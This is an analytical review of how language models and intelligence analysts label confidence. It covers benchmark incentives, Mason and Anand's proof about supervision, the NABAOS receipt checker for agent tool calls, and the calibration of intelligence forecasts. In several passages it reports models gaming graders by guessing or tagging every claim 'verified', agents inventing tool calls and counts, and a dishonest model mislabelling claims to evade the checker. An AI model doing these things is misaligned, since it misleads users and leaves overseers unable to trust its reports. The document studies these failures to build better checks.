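Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines this incentive. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), a paper on a tool for searching corporate archives, summarizes the earlier paper's point that a model does better by guessing, because benchmarks penalize "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. A guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right raises the expected score.

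This scoring trains models not to say "I don't know", the weakest label they can give. Milder labels such as "probably" don't affect the score, just as they didn't under the right-or-wrong reward that Damani and colleagues replaced.

A grader can remove the incentive to guess by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, answering is worthwhile only if *p* is above 75 percent.

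Human raters may do more damage than a grader that ignores labels. Suppose a rater can't check an answer's claims and gives a small bonus for assured wording. The tag "verified" then earns the bonus whether or not a claim is true, so the model gets its best rating by writing the tag everywhere and becomes the all-verified model. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Tony Mason and Vaastav Anand assert that supervisors who don't know the truth typically prefer a plausible answer to an abstention. They present no study of raters to support this claim, but their wider argument depends on it only for the direction of the error.

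These incentives come from how developers score models, and developers can change them. Damani and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence, which worked because they had an answer key. A grader without a key can't calculate that reward. Mason and Anand base their case on model claims that have no answer key and that the supervisor lacks the resources to check.

### Confidence that runs the wrong way

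Mason and Anand begin with an experiment on four families of open models: OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. They asked the models questions and then asked, "How confident are you in this answer?" Some questions concerned common facts, and others concerned true facts that sound false, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped. Others asked about plausible inventions, like a syndrome with a made-up name, or obvious ones, like treaties that never existed. The rest had no knowable answer, such as a question about what was in the next room.

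The models' stated confidence was moderate on correct answers to factual questions and highest on plausible fabrications. AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 across the model families, so a reader who always trusted the more confident of two answers would do worse than chance.

The paper reports too little about this experiment to support a general conclusion. It omits how many questions the models answered, which family got which score, and how the researchers graded the answers. It evaluates other signals by how well they separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right responses from wrong ones. If the confidence test used the same division, a model that correctly replied, with high confidence, that no such syndrome exists would count as a failure.

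Questions about invented syndromes and treaties are also a poor sample of what people ask. Before any confidence training, the small models in Cacioli's study and in the one by Li and colleagues scored slightly above chance on more ordinary questions, so their labels were nearly uninformative but not inverted.

A consistent inversion would be useful, because a reader who knew about it could treat high confidence as a warning. That would turn the range of 0.28 to 0.36 into 0.64 to 0.72, about as good as anything else Mason and Anand extracted from the text. Response length scored 0.63, and combinations of text features never exceeded 0.70. If the inversion is real, the text does carry information about reliability, but someone has to compare the labels with the truth before a reader can know which way to read them.

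### The proof and its assumptions

The paper's formal argument starts from a question such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In another there is no such researcher, and an honest model abstains. Mason and Anand assume that the response depends only on the question, and they require the model to respond correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in each world. The model would then have to report the conclusion and abstain, each with probability at least 1 − ε. The two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no model can meet the requirement.

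The arithmetic is correct, but real models don't fit the assumption well. A model's response also depends on its weights, which come from training on text from the user's world. If Dr. Yamamoto's study exists, the model may have been trained on it. The definition of honesty is also too narrow to cover labels, because it accepts only a correct answer or an abstention. A model that can't tell the two worlds apart and labels its answer "40 percent" could be perfectly calibrated and still count as dishonest.

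Mason and Anand then let the model consult documents, and ask whether a supervisor could train it to be honest:

1. The supervisor has a limited budget, and checking the answer about Dr. Yamamoto would cost more than that.
2. The supervisor therefore sees the same thing in both worlds, namely the question and the answer with no verdict on its truth.
3. The supervisor gives the same reward in both worlds, so training changes the model's weights in the same way.
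4. The model therefore can't learn to answer in one world and abstain in the other.

Mason and Anand proved the third step in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They argue for the fourth informally, and it doesn't follow. One set of weights can produce different responses to different documents, and the documents may differ between the two worlds. A model trained on questions that are easy to check could learn to abstain when its documents don't mention a study, and then do the same on questions that are hard to check. Damani and colleagues found gains on unfamiliar subjects, which is modest evidence that such learning can carry over.

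The argument also requires that the supervisor never check claims of this kind. Even occasional checks would produce different verdicts in the two worlds, and training could use those verdicts to reward the model. Many claims are easy to check. For example, anyone who can open the file can check the boiler's installation date. Mason and Anand's theorem is about what a model can learn, yet they oddly limit their results to supervision after deployment and exclude the preparation of training data, where annotators can spend longer on each example.

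If nobody can check a claim, a reader who has only the text can't determine whether its label is honest. Mason and Anand add that using more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on, because no step adds information. This limit doesn't apply to a judge who goes back to the original source. It also might not apply to a judge who knows more about the subject than the AI does, a possibility that the formal model leaves out. The small Llama model that was more accurate than GPT-4o at rating GPT-4o's answers had no access to outside records.

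A further experiment in the paper gives a sense of how much checking is worth. Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four models, half of them questions with no valid answer, and counted appropriate abstentions as correct. Without any checks, 75.8 percent of responses were acceptable. They then let a program choose 30 percent of the responses for verification:

| How the program chose responses to verify | Acceptable responses after verification |
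|---|---|
| No verification | 75.8% |
| By length | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup of cited sources | 91.8% |

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible next words. The paper's main recommendation is that developers make this internal signal available to users. Verifying 30 percent of responses at random would bring the total to about 83 percent if every check fixed the error it found. Most of the improvement therefore comes from checking at all, and entropy adds only 2.6 percentage points over a word count. Entropy also misleads when a model cites sources, because it is lower for invented citations than for real ones the model recalls. To catch the invented ones, the program had to look up whether the cited work exists.

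### Signed receipts for tool calls

Basu's checker for AI agents, called NABAOS, compares an agent's claims with a record of what its tools returned. Its categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that began to classify the valid sources of knowledge around the second century CE. Later thinkers added knowledge from absence. The checker applies a different test to each category:

| Nyāya category | Kind of claim | What the checker tests |
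|---|---|---|
| *Pratyakṣa*, perception | Direct tool output | Whether the stated counts and facts match the record |
| *Anumāna*, inference | Conclusion from tool output | Whether the premises appear in the record |
| *Upamāna*, comparison | Analogy | Whether the comparison is valid |
| *Śabda*, testimony | Report from an outside source | Whether the agent fetched the source |
| *Abhāva*, absence | "Nothing found" | Whether the tool returned no results |

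Claims that fit none of these are "ungrounded", and the checker flags them as impossible to verify.

The record consists of receipts. Suppose that a user asks an agent for emails from Alice:

1. The runtime, which is the program that runs the agent, calls the email tool itself, so the model never carries out the call.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts such as the senders' names, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes.
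3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key. It gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
4. The model writes its response and tags each claim with a category and the receipt that supports it.
5. The checker looks up each receipt, confirms the signature and runs the test for that category.
6. The user sees the response with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" to "Unreliable", or "Ungrounded".

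If the model invents a tool call, the checker finds no receipt for it. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the numbers don't match. The checker tests inferences much less strictly. "Alice is worried about the deadline" passes if the record contains emails from Alice. Basu acknowledges that the checker doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid, so it could pass a miscalculated warranty date if the record contained the installation date and the warranty term.

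The signature protects the user against the model, but not against the company that runs the agent. Basu signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same key to create and confirm a signature, so anyone who can confirm a receipt can also forge one. Even this much protection is unusual. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

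Basu's comparison with other methods is the most direct evidence that checking records detects more errors than examining text alone. All the methods were tested on the same 1,800 scenarios. One asked the model the same thing twice and flagged claims that changed. It caught 45 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 12 percent of clean responses. A classifier that used features of the response, such as the density of its claims, caught 68 percent with 10 percent false alarms. NABAOS, which checks claims against receipts, caught 91 percent with 4 percent false alarms. The classifier's detection rate fell from 72.4 percent in English to 55.1 percent in Chinese, but NABAOS's fell only from 92.8 to 88.7 percent, because a receipt records the same counts and names regardless of the user's language.

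The 91 percent may be slightly too high. The benchmark contains equal numbers of six types of error, and the detection rates for the six types average 87 percent. They range from 78.4 percent for invented sources to 94.2 percent for invented tool calls. The rates by language do average 91 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The trust levels separated right claims from wrong ones well:

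| Trust level | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| Fully Verified | 98.7% |
| Mostly Verified | 94.2% |
| Partial | 82.5% |
| Ungrounded | 71.2% |
| Unreliable | 23.4% |

The checker's design ranks "Ungrounded" lowest in confidence, but Ungrounded claims were accurate far more often than "Unreliable" ones. This is because a claim is rated "Unreliable" when it fails a check, such as when a number contradicts the receipt, and "Ungrounded" when there is nothing to check it against. Ungrounded claims come from the model's memory, so they are roughly as accurate as the model is when it answers from memory. A reader who discarded them as false would lose far more true claims than false ones.

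The figure for "Unreliable" would differ in ordinary use. Two thirds of the scenarios contained a planted error, so at the reported detection and false alarm rates, about 98 percent of the responses that NABAOS flagged contained one. If only one response in 100 contained an error, about four in five flagged responses would contain no error at the same rates.

The benchmark also favors the checker because each of the six types of planted error corresponds to something the checker looks for: an invented call, a wrong count, a wrong fact, an inference presented as fact, a false "nothing found" or an invented source. The scenarios don't test errors outside this list, such as a paraphrase that subtly distorts an email or a bad inference from correct premises, both of which Basu says the checker can miss.

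NABAOS also depends partly on the labels it is supposed to replace. Models followed the instruction to tag their claims only 85 to 92 percent of the time. When the tags are missing, the checker treats the whole response as ungrounded, however well the record supports it. Wrong tags can also cause errors. NABAOS caught 82.3 percent of inferences presented as facts, and Basu concedes that a systematically dishonest model could tag every claim as tool output. The checker could still detect such a model's invented tool calls and false counts, because it doesn't need tags to do so.

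### Tags set by a script

INDRA, the archive tool that Akselrad and Proctor describe, assigns one important label with a script that uses no language model. Researchers use INDRA to question large collections of documents that tobacco, oil and chemical companies disclosed in lawsuits. The researcher selects the documents, and the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, can retrieve nothing else. Claude can still draw on its training, so the script looks for claims that are absent from the selected documents and tags them "[DK]", for domain knowledge. Other tags mark interpretations and passages written from a viewpoint the user requested.

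The "[DK]" tag is a warning about where a claim came from, and a tagged claim can still be true. In early work with INDRA, the model cited a 1971 letter by its exact archive number. The letter is real, but it wasn't among the selected documents, and the model had memorized the number in training. The claim got a "[DK]" tag because the researcher couldn't confirm it from the material at hand.

Akselrad and Proctor report good results for a related script, which compares every quotation with the text of the source. Given the same documents, INDRA invented none of its 3,643 quotations, while the same model without safeguards invented a handful. The difference in attribution was larger. The unprotected model credited real quotations to the wrong document 5.1 percent of the time with a light load of documents and 9.2 percent with a heavy one, compared with 0.5 and 0.6 percent for INDRA. These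 are the developers' own tests, and they cover only quotations. Akselrad and Proctor give no figure for how often the "[DK]" tags are correct. Checking those tags is harder because a script can find a quotation by matching characters, but a paraphrase may share few words with its source.

### Labels set by a formula

Ozturk and Aydiner ran into this difficulty when they tested the evidence scores for their Knowledge Layer Model, a record format that uses a formula to assign labels such as "stable" or "speculative". Their word-overlap score was higher on average for claims the source contradicted (0.890) than for claims it supported (0.780). It also ranked contradicted claims above claims the source didn't address.

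They also built a separate detector that compares numbers, dates, names and negations. On claims constructed for the test, it caught 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported claims. They then tried it on 236 answers that a model had generated in live use. The main version, which also flagged claims the source didn't mention, caught 33 of 59 invented answers and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 clean ones, so it raised more false alarms than correct flags. The detection rate fell from 88 to 56 percent, and the detector failed the standard they had set in advance. Basu has published no comparable test of NABAOS on live answers, and this result is a reason to expect lower figures outside its benchmark.

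Another weakness of the label formula is that the model's stated confidence can change the label, even though a program assigns it. An answer qualifies as "probable" if its evidence score is at least 0.35 and the model's stated confidence is at least 0.45. Suppose an answer has an evidence score of 0.40 and meets none of the conditions for the other labels. The formula labels it "uncertain" at a stated confidence of 0.40 and "probable" at 0.50, although the evidence is the same.

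Ozturk and Aydiner have not finished testing whether the labels are consistent or match accuracy. When they ran six checks on one record from the live product, it passed one, failed three and lacked what the other two needed. The check it passed confirmed that its signature was authentic, even though its contents failed verification. Both are affiliated with Nage AI, which maintains the format and develops the product, and no outside group has replicated their results. Their negative findings run against this interest, which they disclose, so those findings are more credible than the favorable ones.

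### What agreement with a record proves

Defenders of self-assigned labels can reply that all of these systems measure consistency with a record, which may itself be wrong. Basu grants that "Fully Verified" means only that a claim agrees with the receipts. If a tool's data are right 95 percent of the time, claims that copy those data perfectly are also right 95 percent of the time, and a better checker cannot raise that figure. The 98.7 percent for "Fully Verified" therefore depends heavily on simulated tools that seldom returned wrong data.

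The problem is worse when a record was written to deceive. An answer based on such a record could quote it exactly and still mislead. Tobacco companies knew by the 1970s that courts might one day publish their files, and they told employees to write accordingly. Akselrad and Proctor report that INDRA may take a private memo's statement that "smoking is an adult custom only" at face value, when a historian would recognize that it was written for future readers. In one test session, INDRA read Exxon's employee magazines and concluded that the company took climate seriously, although Exxon had by then begun a campaign against the scientific consensus.

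Outside checks also help little where there is no record to check against. Lin and colleagues wanted labels for economic forecasts and open problems in mathematics, which no receipt or archive can settle in advance. NABAOS would label most such claims "Ungrounded", and it would give the same label to the claim that 2024 was a leap year and to a wild guess about next year's interest rates. The model's own confidence may be the only way to tell these claims apart.

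## The case for standard terms, from intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts spend much of their time on claims that no record can settle in advance, such as whether one country will invade another next year. Supporters of standard terms argue that labels on such claims become informative when an organization defines each term, requires its writers to use the terms, and later scores the labels against events. The analyst still assigns the label, but anyone who knows the outcomes can calculate the label's precision. US and British agencies have defined their terms and told analysts to use them, but scoring is much rarer. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, note that intelligence organizations seldom keep objective records of their forecasts' accuracy.

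### Sherman Kent and "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the wording.

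Kent tells this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) to explain why he wanted a fixed vocabulary. The vague phrase had misled a reader and let the board approve a joint judgment that its members didn't share. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They soon decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify and that readers would miss them. They then started from the numbers instead and defined only five ranges between certainty and impossibility, with "probable" at about 75 percent, give or take 12.

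Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that writers must never modify it, because "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility" implies odds without stating them. The rule separates claims with low odds from claims whose odds can't be estimated, much as Basu's checker separates "Unreliable" claims from "Ungrounded" ones. Kent also objected to "reportedly" when used without further comment, because it gives the source of a claim but not its reliability, and the reports that reached his office ranged from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense.

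Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought his chart gave language a bogus precision. He conceded one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chooses a term. He never got the chart into the estimates. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

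*Value of Precision* (2017) describes a misunderstanding with worse consequences, in the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military planners put the odds of success at thirty percent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable.

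### The American and British tables

ODNI now requires US analysts to choose likelihood terms from a table of seven ranges. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets a similar "probability yardstick", which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) presents. Both have more steps than Kent's chart:

| Kent | ODNI | PHIA |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% |
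| none | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% |
| none | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% |

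The same word can have different ranges in different tables. An American analyst may call an event with a 40 percent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. Kent accepted "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", but PHIA places it a step lower. PHIA's ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 52 percent has no exact term to use. PHIA prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55 percent could make a judgment look more precise than it is.

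Both bodies separate likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, which is how sound the basis for that estimate is. An analyst who has inspected a coin can give heads a 50 percent chance with high confidence, but might give the same estimate with low confidence for an election between two unknown candidates. ODNI lists the quality and quantity of sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic as possible grounds for confidence. PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low, and adds that it can indicate how susceptible a judgment is to change. This makes the ratings testable, since low-confidence estimates should change more when new information arrives.

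ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. It defines judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. In the boiler example, the installation date in the file is information, the five-year warranty term is an assumption, and the end date is a judgment. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst must state it and should explain what follows if it is wrong. An assistant that followed this rule would add that the end date would be March 2031 if the warranty lasted ten years.

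These rules have limits even as written. ODNI tells agencies to review their reports against its standards, and notes that clear wording makes it possible to assess accuracy. But its directive doesn't require them to record how often events that analysts called "likely" happened. Many sentences may also contain no likelihood term. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examines 50 words in the main judgments of US estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, appearing more than 700 times.

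### The Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes supply the best evidence that analysts' labels can match outcomes. They studied reports that 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions, the analysts put a number beside each forecast, from 0 to 10 chances in ten, but these numbers did not appear in the finished reports. One analyst wrote, for example, that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

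The division's reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The others were explanations of events or forecasts that applied only if something else happened first. Of the unconditional forecasts, 1,943 had numbers, while the rest used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to translate into numbers. Two experts from outside the division established what had happened. They found a clear outcome for 1,562 forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes analyzed 1,514 of these after smaller exclusions.

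The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which splits into the three parts that the score always has:

$$0.074=\underbrace{0.240}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{0.182}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{0.016}_{\text{calibration}}$$

A forecaster who always gave the events' overall frequency as the probability would have scored 0.240. Based on the resolution term, the analysts' forecasts accounted for 76 percent of this variation in outcomes. The square root of the calibration term is about 0.13, so the stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points.

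The Canadian analysts' forecasts had an AUROC of 0.94, but this doesn't measure the same thing as the 0.65 to 0.71 that language models reached on new subjects after confidence training. The language-model figure shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while the Canadian figure shows how well the analysts' probabilities separated events that happened from events that didn't. An analyst therefore gets credit for saying "1 in 10" about a war that doesn't happen. An equivalent test would check whether the analysts were more confident in the 94 percent of cases they called correctly than in the 6 percent they missed, which Mandel and Barnes don't report.

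When the analysts' percentages were off, they were usually too cautious. On average, stated confidence was 7.6 percentage points lower than accuracy. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, where people are usually most overconfident, and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at separating events from non-events, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.91.

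Because the error had a consistent direction, Mandel and Barnes could correct it after the fact. They converted each forecast *f* to a more extreme value *t*:

$$t=\frac{f^{a}}{f^{a}+(1-f)^{a}}$$

This raises the odds to the power *a*, and a value of 2.2 worked best. With that value, a forecast of 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes about 11 to 1, or 92 percent. Mandel and Barnes then rounded the results to the division's own scale, so 7.5 chances in ten became 9. The typical gap fell from 13 to 5 percentage points. The correction resembles rewriting the sorting model's key. They chose the exponent using the same forecasts on which they tested it, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Their correction also turns every 9 in 10 into a certainty, which seems risky to report to a government. They advise other agencies to study their own errors before making their forecasts more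 extreme.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) question how far the result extends. Tetlock had earlier found that political experts were overconfident and that even the best explained only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes. But many of those forecasts covered five years or more, and the experts were anonymous. In the Canadian sample, 96 percent of forecasts covered less than a year, and the analysts were accountable for them. Tetlock and Mellers also suspect that the questions were easy, because more than half of the forecasts earned a nearly perfect score. Experts rated 55 percent of the forecasts as "harder", but they did this after the events, when an outcome can look more predictable than it was.

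A nearly perfect score can't settle this dispute, because it could come from easy questions or from skilled analysts. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, partly addresses this problem. It covers 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 had terms and outcomes that the researchers could code. This time the researchers themselves translated words such as "likely" into numbers, and they again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. Forecasts that analysts had marked as key judgments were as accurate as the rest. This counts against the idea that many trivial forecasts had inflated the scores, although key judgments can also be easy.

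### What readers take from the terms

The Canadian scores show how well the analysts' labels matched events, but policymakers who read the finished reports saw only the words. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how closely readers' interpretations matched ODNI's table. In the study, 924 members of the public read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the analysts meant.

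The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw only the words, another could click on a link to the full table, and a third could hover over a term to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Average agreement with the table was 32 percent for words alone and 66 percent with brackets. Neither the link nor the hover text showed a clear benefit. One reason may be that readers seldom use such aids. In an earlier survey about climate reports, participants opened the table only about one time in eight.

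Wintle and colleagues measured agreement strictly, dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of both. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 percent overlaps with ODNI's range of 55 to 80 by 10 points out of 25, and so scores only 40 percent, even though the reader's whole range is inside the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, called the measure unduly punitive and reanalyzed the data with a different one. The differences between formats and between terms remained much the same. The 32 percent therefore makes readers seem to go wrong more often than they do, but the advantage of putting numbers in the sentence remains.

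People in the profession have trouble with the terms too. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets to judge how likely it was that people in a network chart belonged to an insurgent group. The links in the chart showed probability through standard terms, mostly British, or through the darkness or thickness of the line. Participants didn't fully follow the official meanings of the words, and their estimates varied widely between participants. They were more sensitive to the intended probability with words than with line thickness, but no more sensitive than with darkness. None of them were native English speakers, which may have added to the disagreement, though this is also realistic for allies who share reports.

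An agency can also base its table on the meanings people already give the words. Ho and colleagues (2015) built a word list from the numbers that Canadian analysts attached to standard terms, then checked it with British analysts. PHIA reports that such research informed its yardstick. But a list based on average usage still doesn't fit readers whose usage is far from average, and an AI assistant's "likely" need not match any of these tables. Printing the range next to the word is simpler and better supported than asking readers to learn a vocabulary.

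### The Admiralty code

The separation of likelihood from confidence has a parallel in how agencies grade raw reports. The British Admiralty developed a code during the Second World War that gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. NATO and other organizations adopted it. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the version that the US Army used:

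| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 1, confirmed by other sources |
| B, usually reliable | 2, probably true |
| C, fairly reliable | 3, possibly true |
| D, not usually reliable | 4, doubtfully true |
| E, unreliable | 5, improbable |
| F, reliability cannot be judged | 6, truth cannot be judged |

Army rules told raters to set the two grades independently. A report would be graded A5 if a reliable source passed on a rumor that conflicted with everything else known, and E1 if an untrustworthy source reported something that others confirmed. In principle, the code therefore separates a claim's provenance from its credibility, which the tags "verified" and "assumed" do not do.

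In practice, raters rarely separated the two grades. Samet describes a field exercise in which the matching pairs, from A1 to F6, made up 87 percent of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74 percent. Some matching is expected because reliable sources are right more often. But a grade that raters give to three quarters of all reports does little to sort them, much like the all-verified model's tag. If a rater copies the source's grade to the content, a reader who treats the two grades as separate evidence counts the source's grade twice. In a follow-up, ratings by officers on an intelligence course differed from the instructors' answers about 15 percent of the time for sources and 49 percent for content, and a flow chart of simple questions didn't help.

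Samet tested how 37 Army captains near the end of their intelligence training interpreted the grades. About three quarters treated the letter and number scales as closely linked, and the number influenced their judgment of a report's truth much more than the letter did. Each officer was fairly consistent about the probability a grade stood for, but the figures varied widely between officers. Samet proposed replacing the code with a single number for the chance that a report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's past record.

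The scale for content also mixes two kinds of label. Grade 1 describes support, meaning that other sources confirm the report, while grades 2 to 5 describe likelihood. Samet asks what a rater should do when a few sources agree on something highly improbable, and the scale provides no good way to decide. Kent objected to the scale's use of "possibly true" as a middle level of probability.

### "High confidence" and the Iraq estimate

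In an October 2002 estimate titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, US intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. The search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles.

One wrong judgment doesn't prove that a label is poorly calibrated. If "high confidence" meant 90 percent, one such judgment in ten should be wrong. But nobody could have scored the Iraq estimate's labels, because it didn't explain them. In a study completed in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence staff, found that estimates in the early 2000s increasingly stated confidence levels "without clear definition or criteria", and gave the Iraq estimate as an example. Readers also had little chance to judge the evidence for themselves. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the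 Intelligence Enterprise*, cites a 2004 US Senate report that faulted the estimate for failing to "explain the details of the reporting".

Agencies struggled to define confidence levels during the reforms that followed, which weakens the argument that the case favors standard terms because the strong label had no fixed meaning. A 2004 law called for reports to express uncertainty or confidence properly, and ODNI's first directive on analytic standards, in 2007, required confidence levels but didn't define them. Agencies agreed on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All gave the most weight to source quality, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior officials were confused when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. ODNI banned that combination in 2015, but agencies were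 still issuing new guidance on confidence in late 2018.

The two labels depend on each other even when they appear in separate sentences. A National Intelligence University study gives an example with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and express moderate confidence in that judgment. But the analyst can't sensibly write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and express low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. According to the study, most reports also appear to default to "moderate," so the rating does little to sort them. The study found that, after years of revised guidance, no one had shown that confidence levels accurately indicate how uncertain a judgment is.

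### Conditions behind the good results

The Canadian division did better than the history of "high confidence" would suggest, but its success can't be credited to standard terms alone, because Mandel and Barnes had no comparison group of similar analysts who wrote without numbers. They cite accountability as a likely cause, since the analysts had to defend each forecast to their managers and to skeptical readers, and knew the consequences of being wrong on an important question. Managers reviewed every forecast and other experts often commented, so several people usually contributed to each number.

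Regular feedback probably wasn't the cause. Mandel and Barnes describe the analysts' caution as a norm that may serve well when analysts get no systematic feedback on their accuracy, and expect feedback to make forecasts crisper. When they scored the forecasts after the fact, they found a bias that nobody could have corrected without scoring. This supports scoring forecasts even where analysts already distinguish well between events that will happen and events that won't.

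A large forecasting tournament sponsored by a US government agency gives firmer evidence on other conditions, because researchers could assign participants at random to different ways of working. Training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy, and together they reduced overconfidence from about 3 percentage points to 1. According to Tetlock and Mellers, the best teams earned Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar periods. People outside the intelligence services thus produced good labels in the tournament, where questions had clear deadlines and outcomes.

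The Canadian figures are also limited to forecasts with clear outcomes. The 1,514 scored forecasts make up only 39 percent of the judgments in the reports. A quarter of all judgments were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did, and nobody scored them. Much of what an AI assistant tags "inferred" is more like these explanations than like a forecast with a date.

Accountability can also distort labels when it punishes one kind of error more than another. The Brier score gives a missed war and a false alarm the same penalty, but politicians don't. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts under attack for a recent failure often learn only to avoid repeating that mistake. They raise more alarms after missing an attack and fewer after a false alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

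## Whether stated probabilities match accuracy

Stated confidence is the easiest label to score because a percentage specifies how often the answers should be right. Answers marked "90 percent" should be right nine times in ten. Tests published in 2026 found typical gaps between stated confidence and accuracy ranging from under 10 percentage points to over 50, sometimes for the same model. Much of the difference comes from how hard the questions are and how the testers chose them.

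### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models directly in *ConfidenceBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over on a table. Another quarter are multi-step calculations, and another ask for exact words from well-known books. The rest ask about things only someone who was there could know, such as the color of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day.

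The researchers asked 15 models to choose one of four options and give the probability that their answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. If a model refused, the researchers recorded a random option at 25 percent confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. Most refusals concerned the books, usually on copyright grounds.

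Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five models did worse than this. The last column of the table gives a second baseline, *a*(1 − *a*), which is the score each model would get by stating its average accuracy *a* after every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating average accuracy |
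|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
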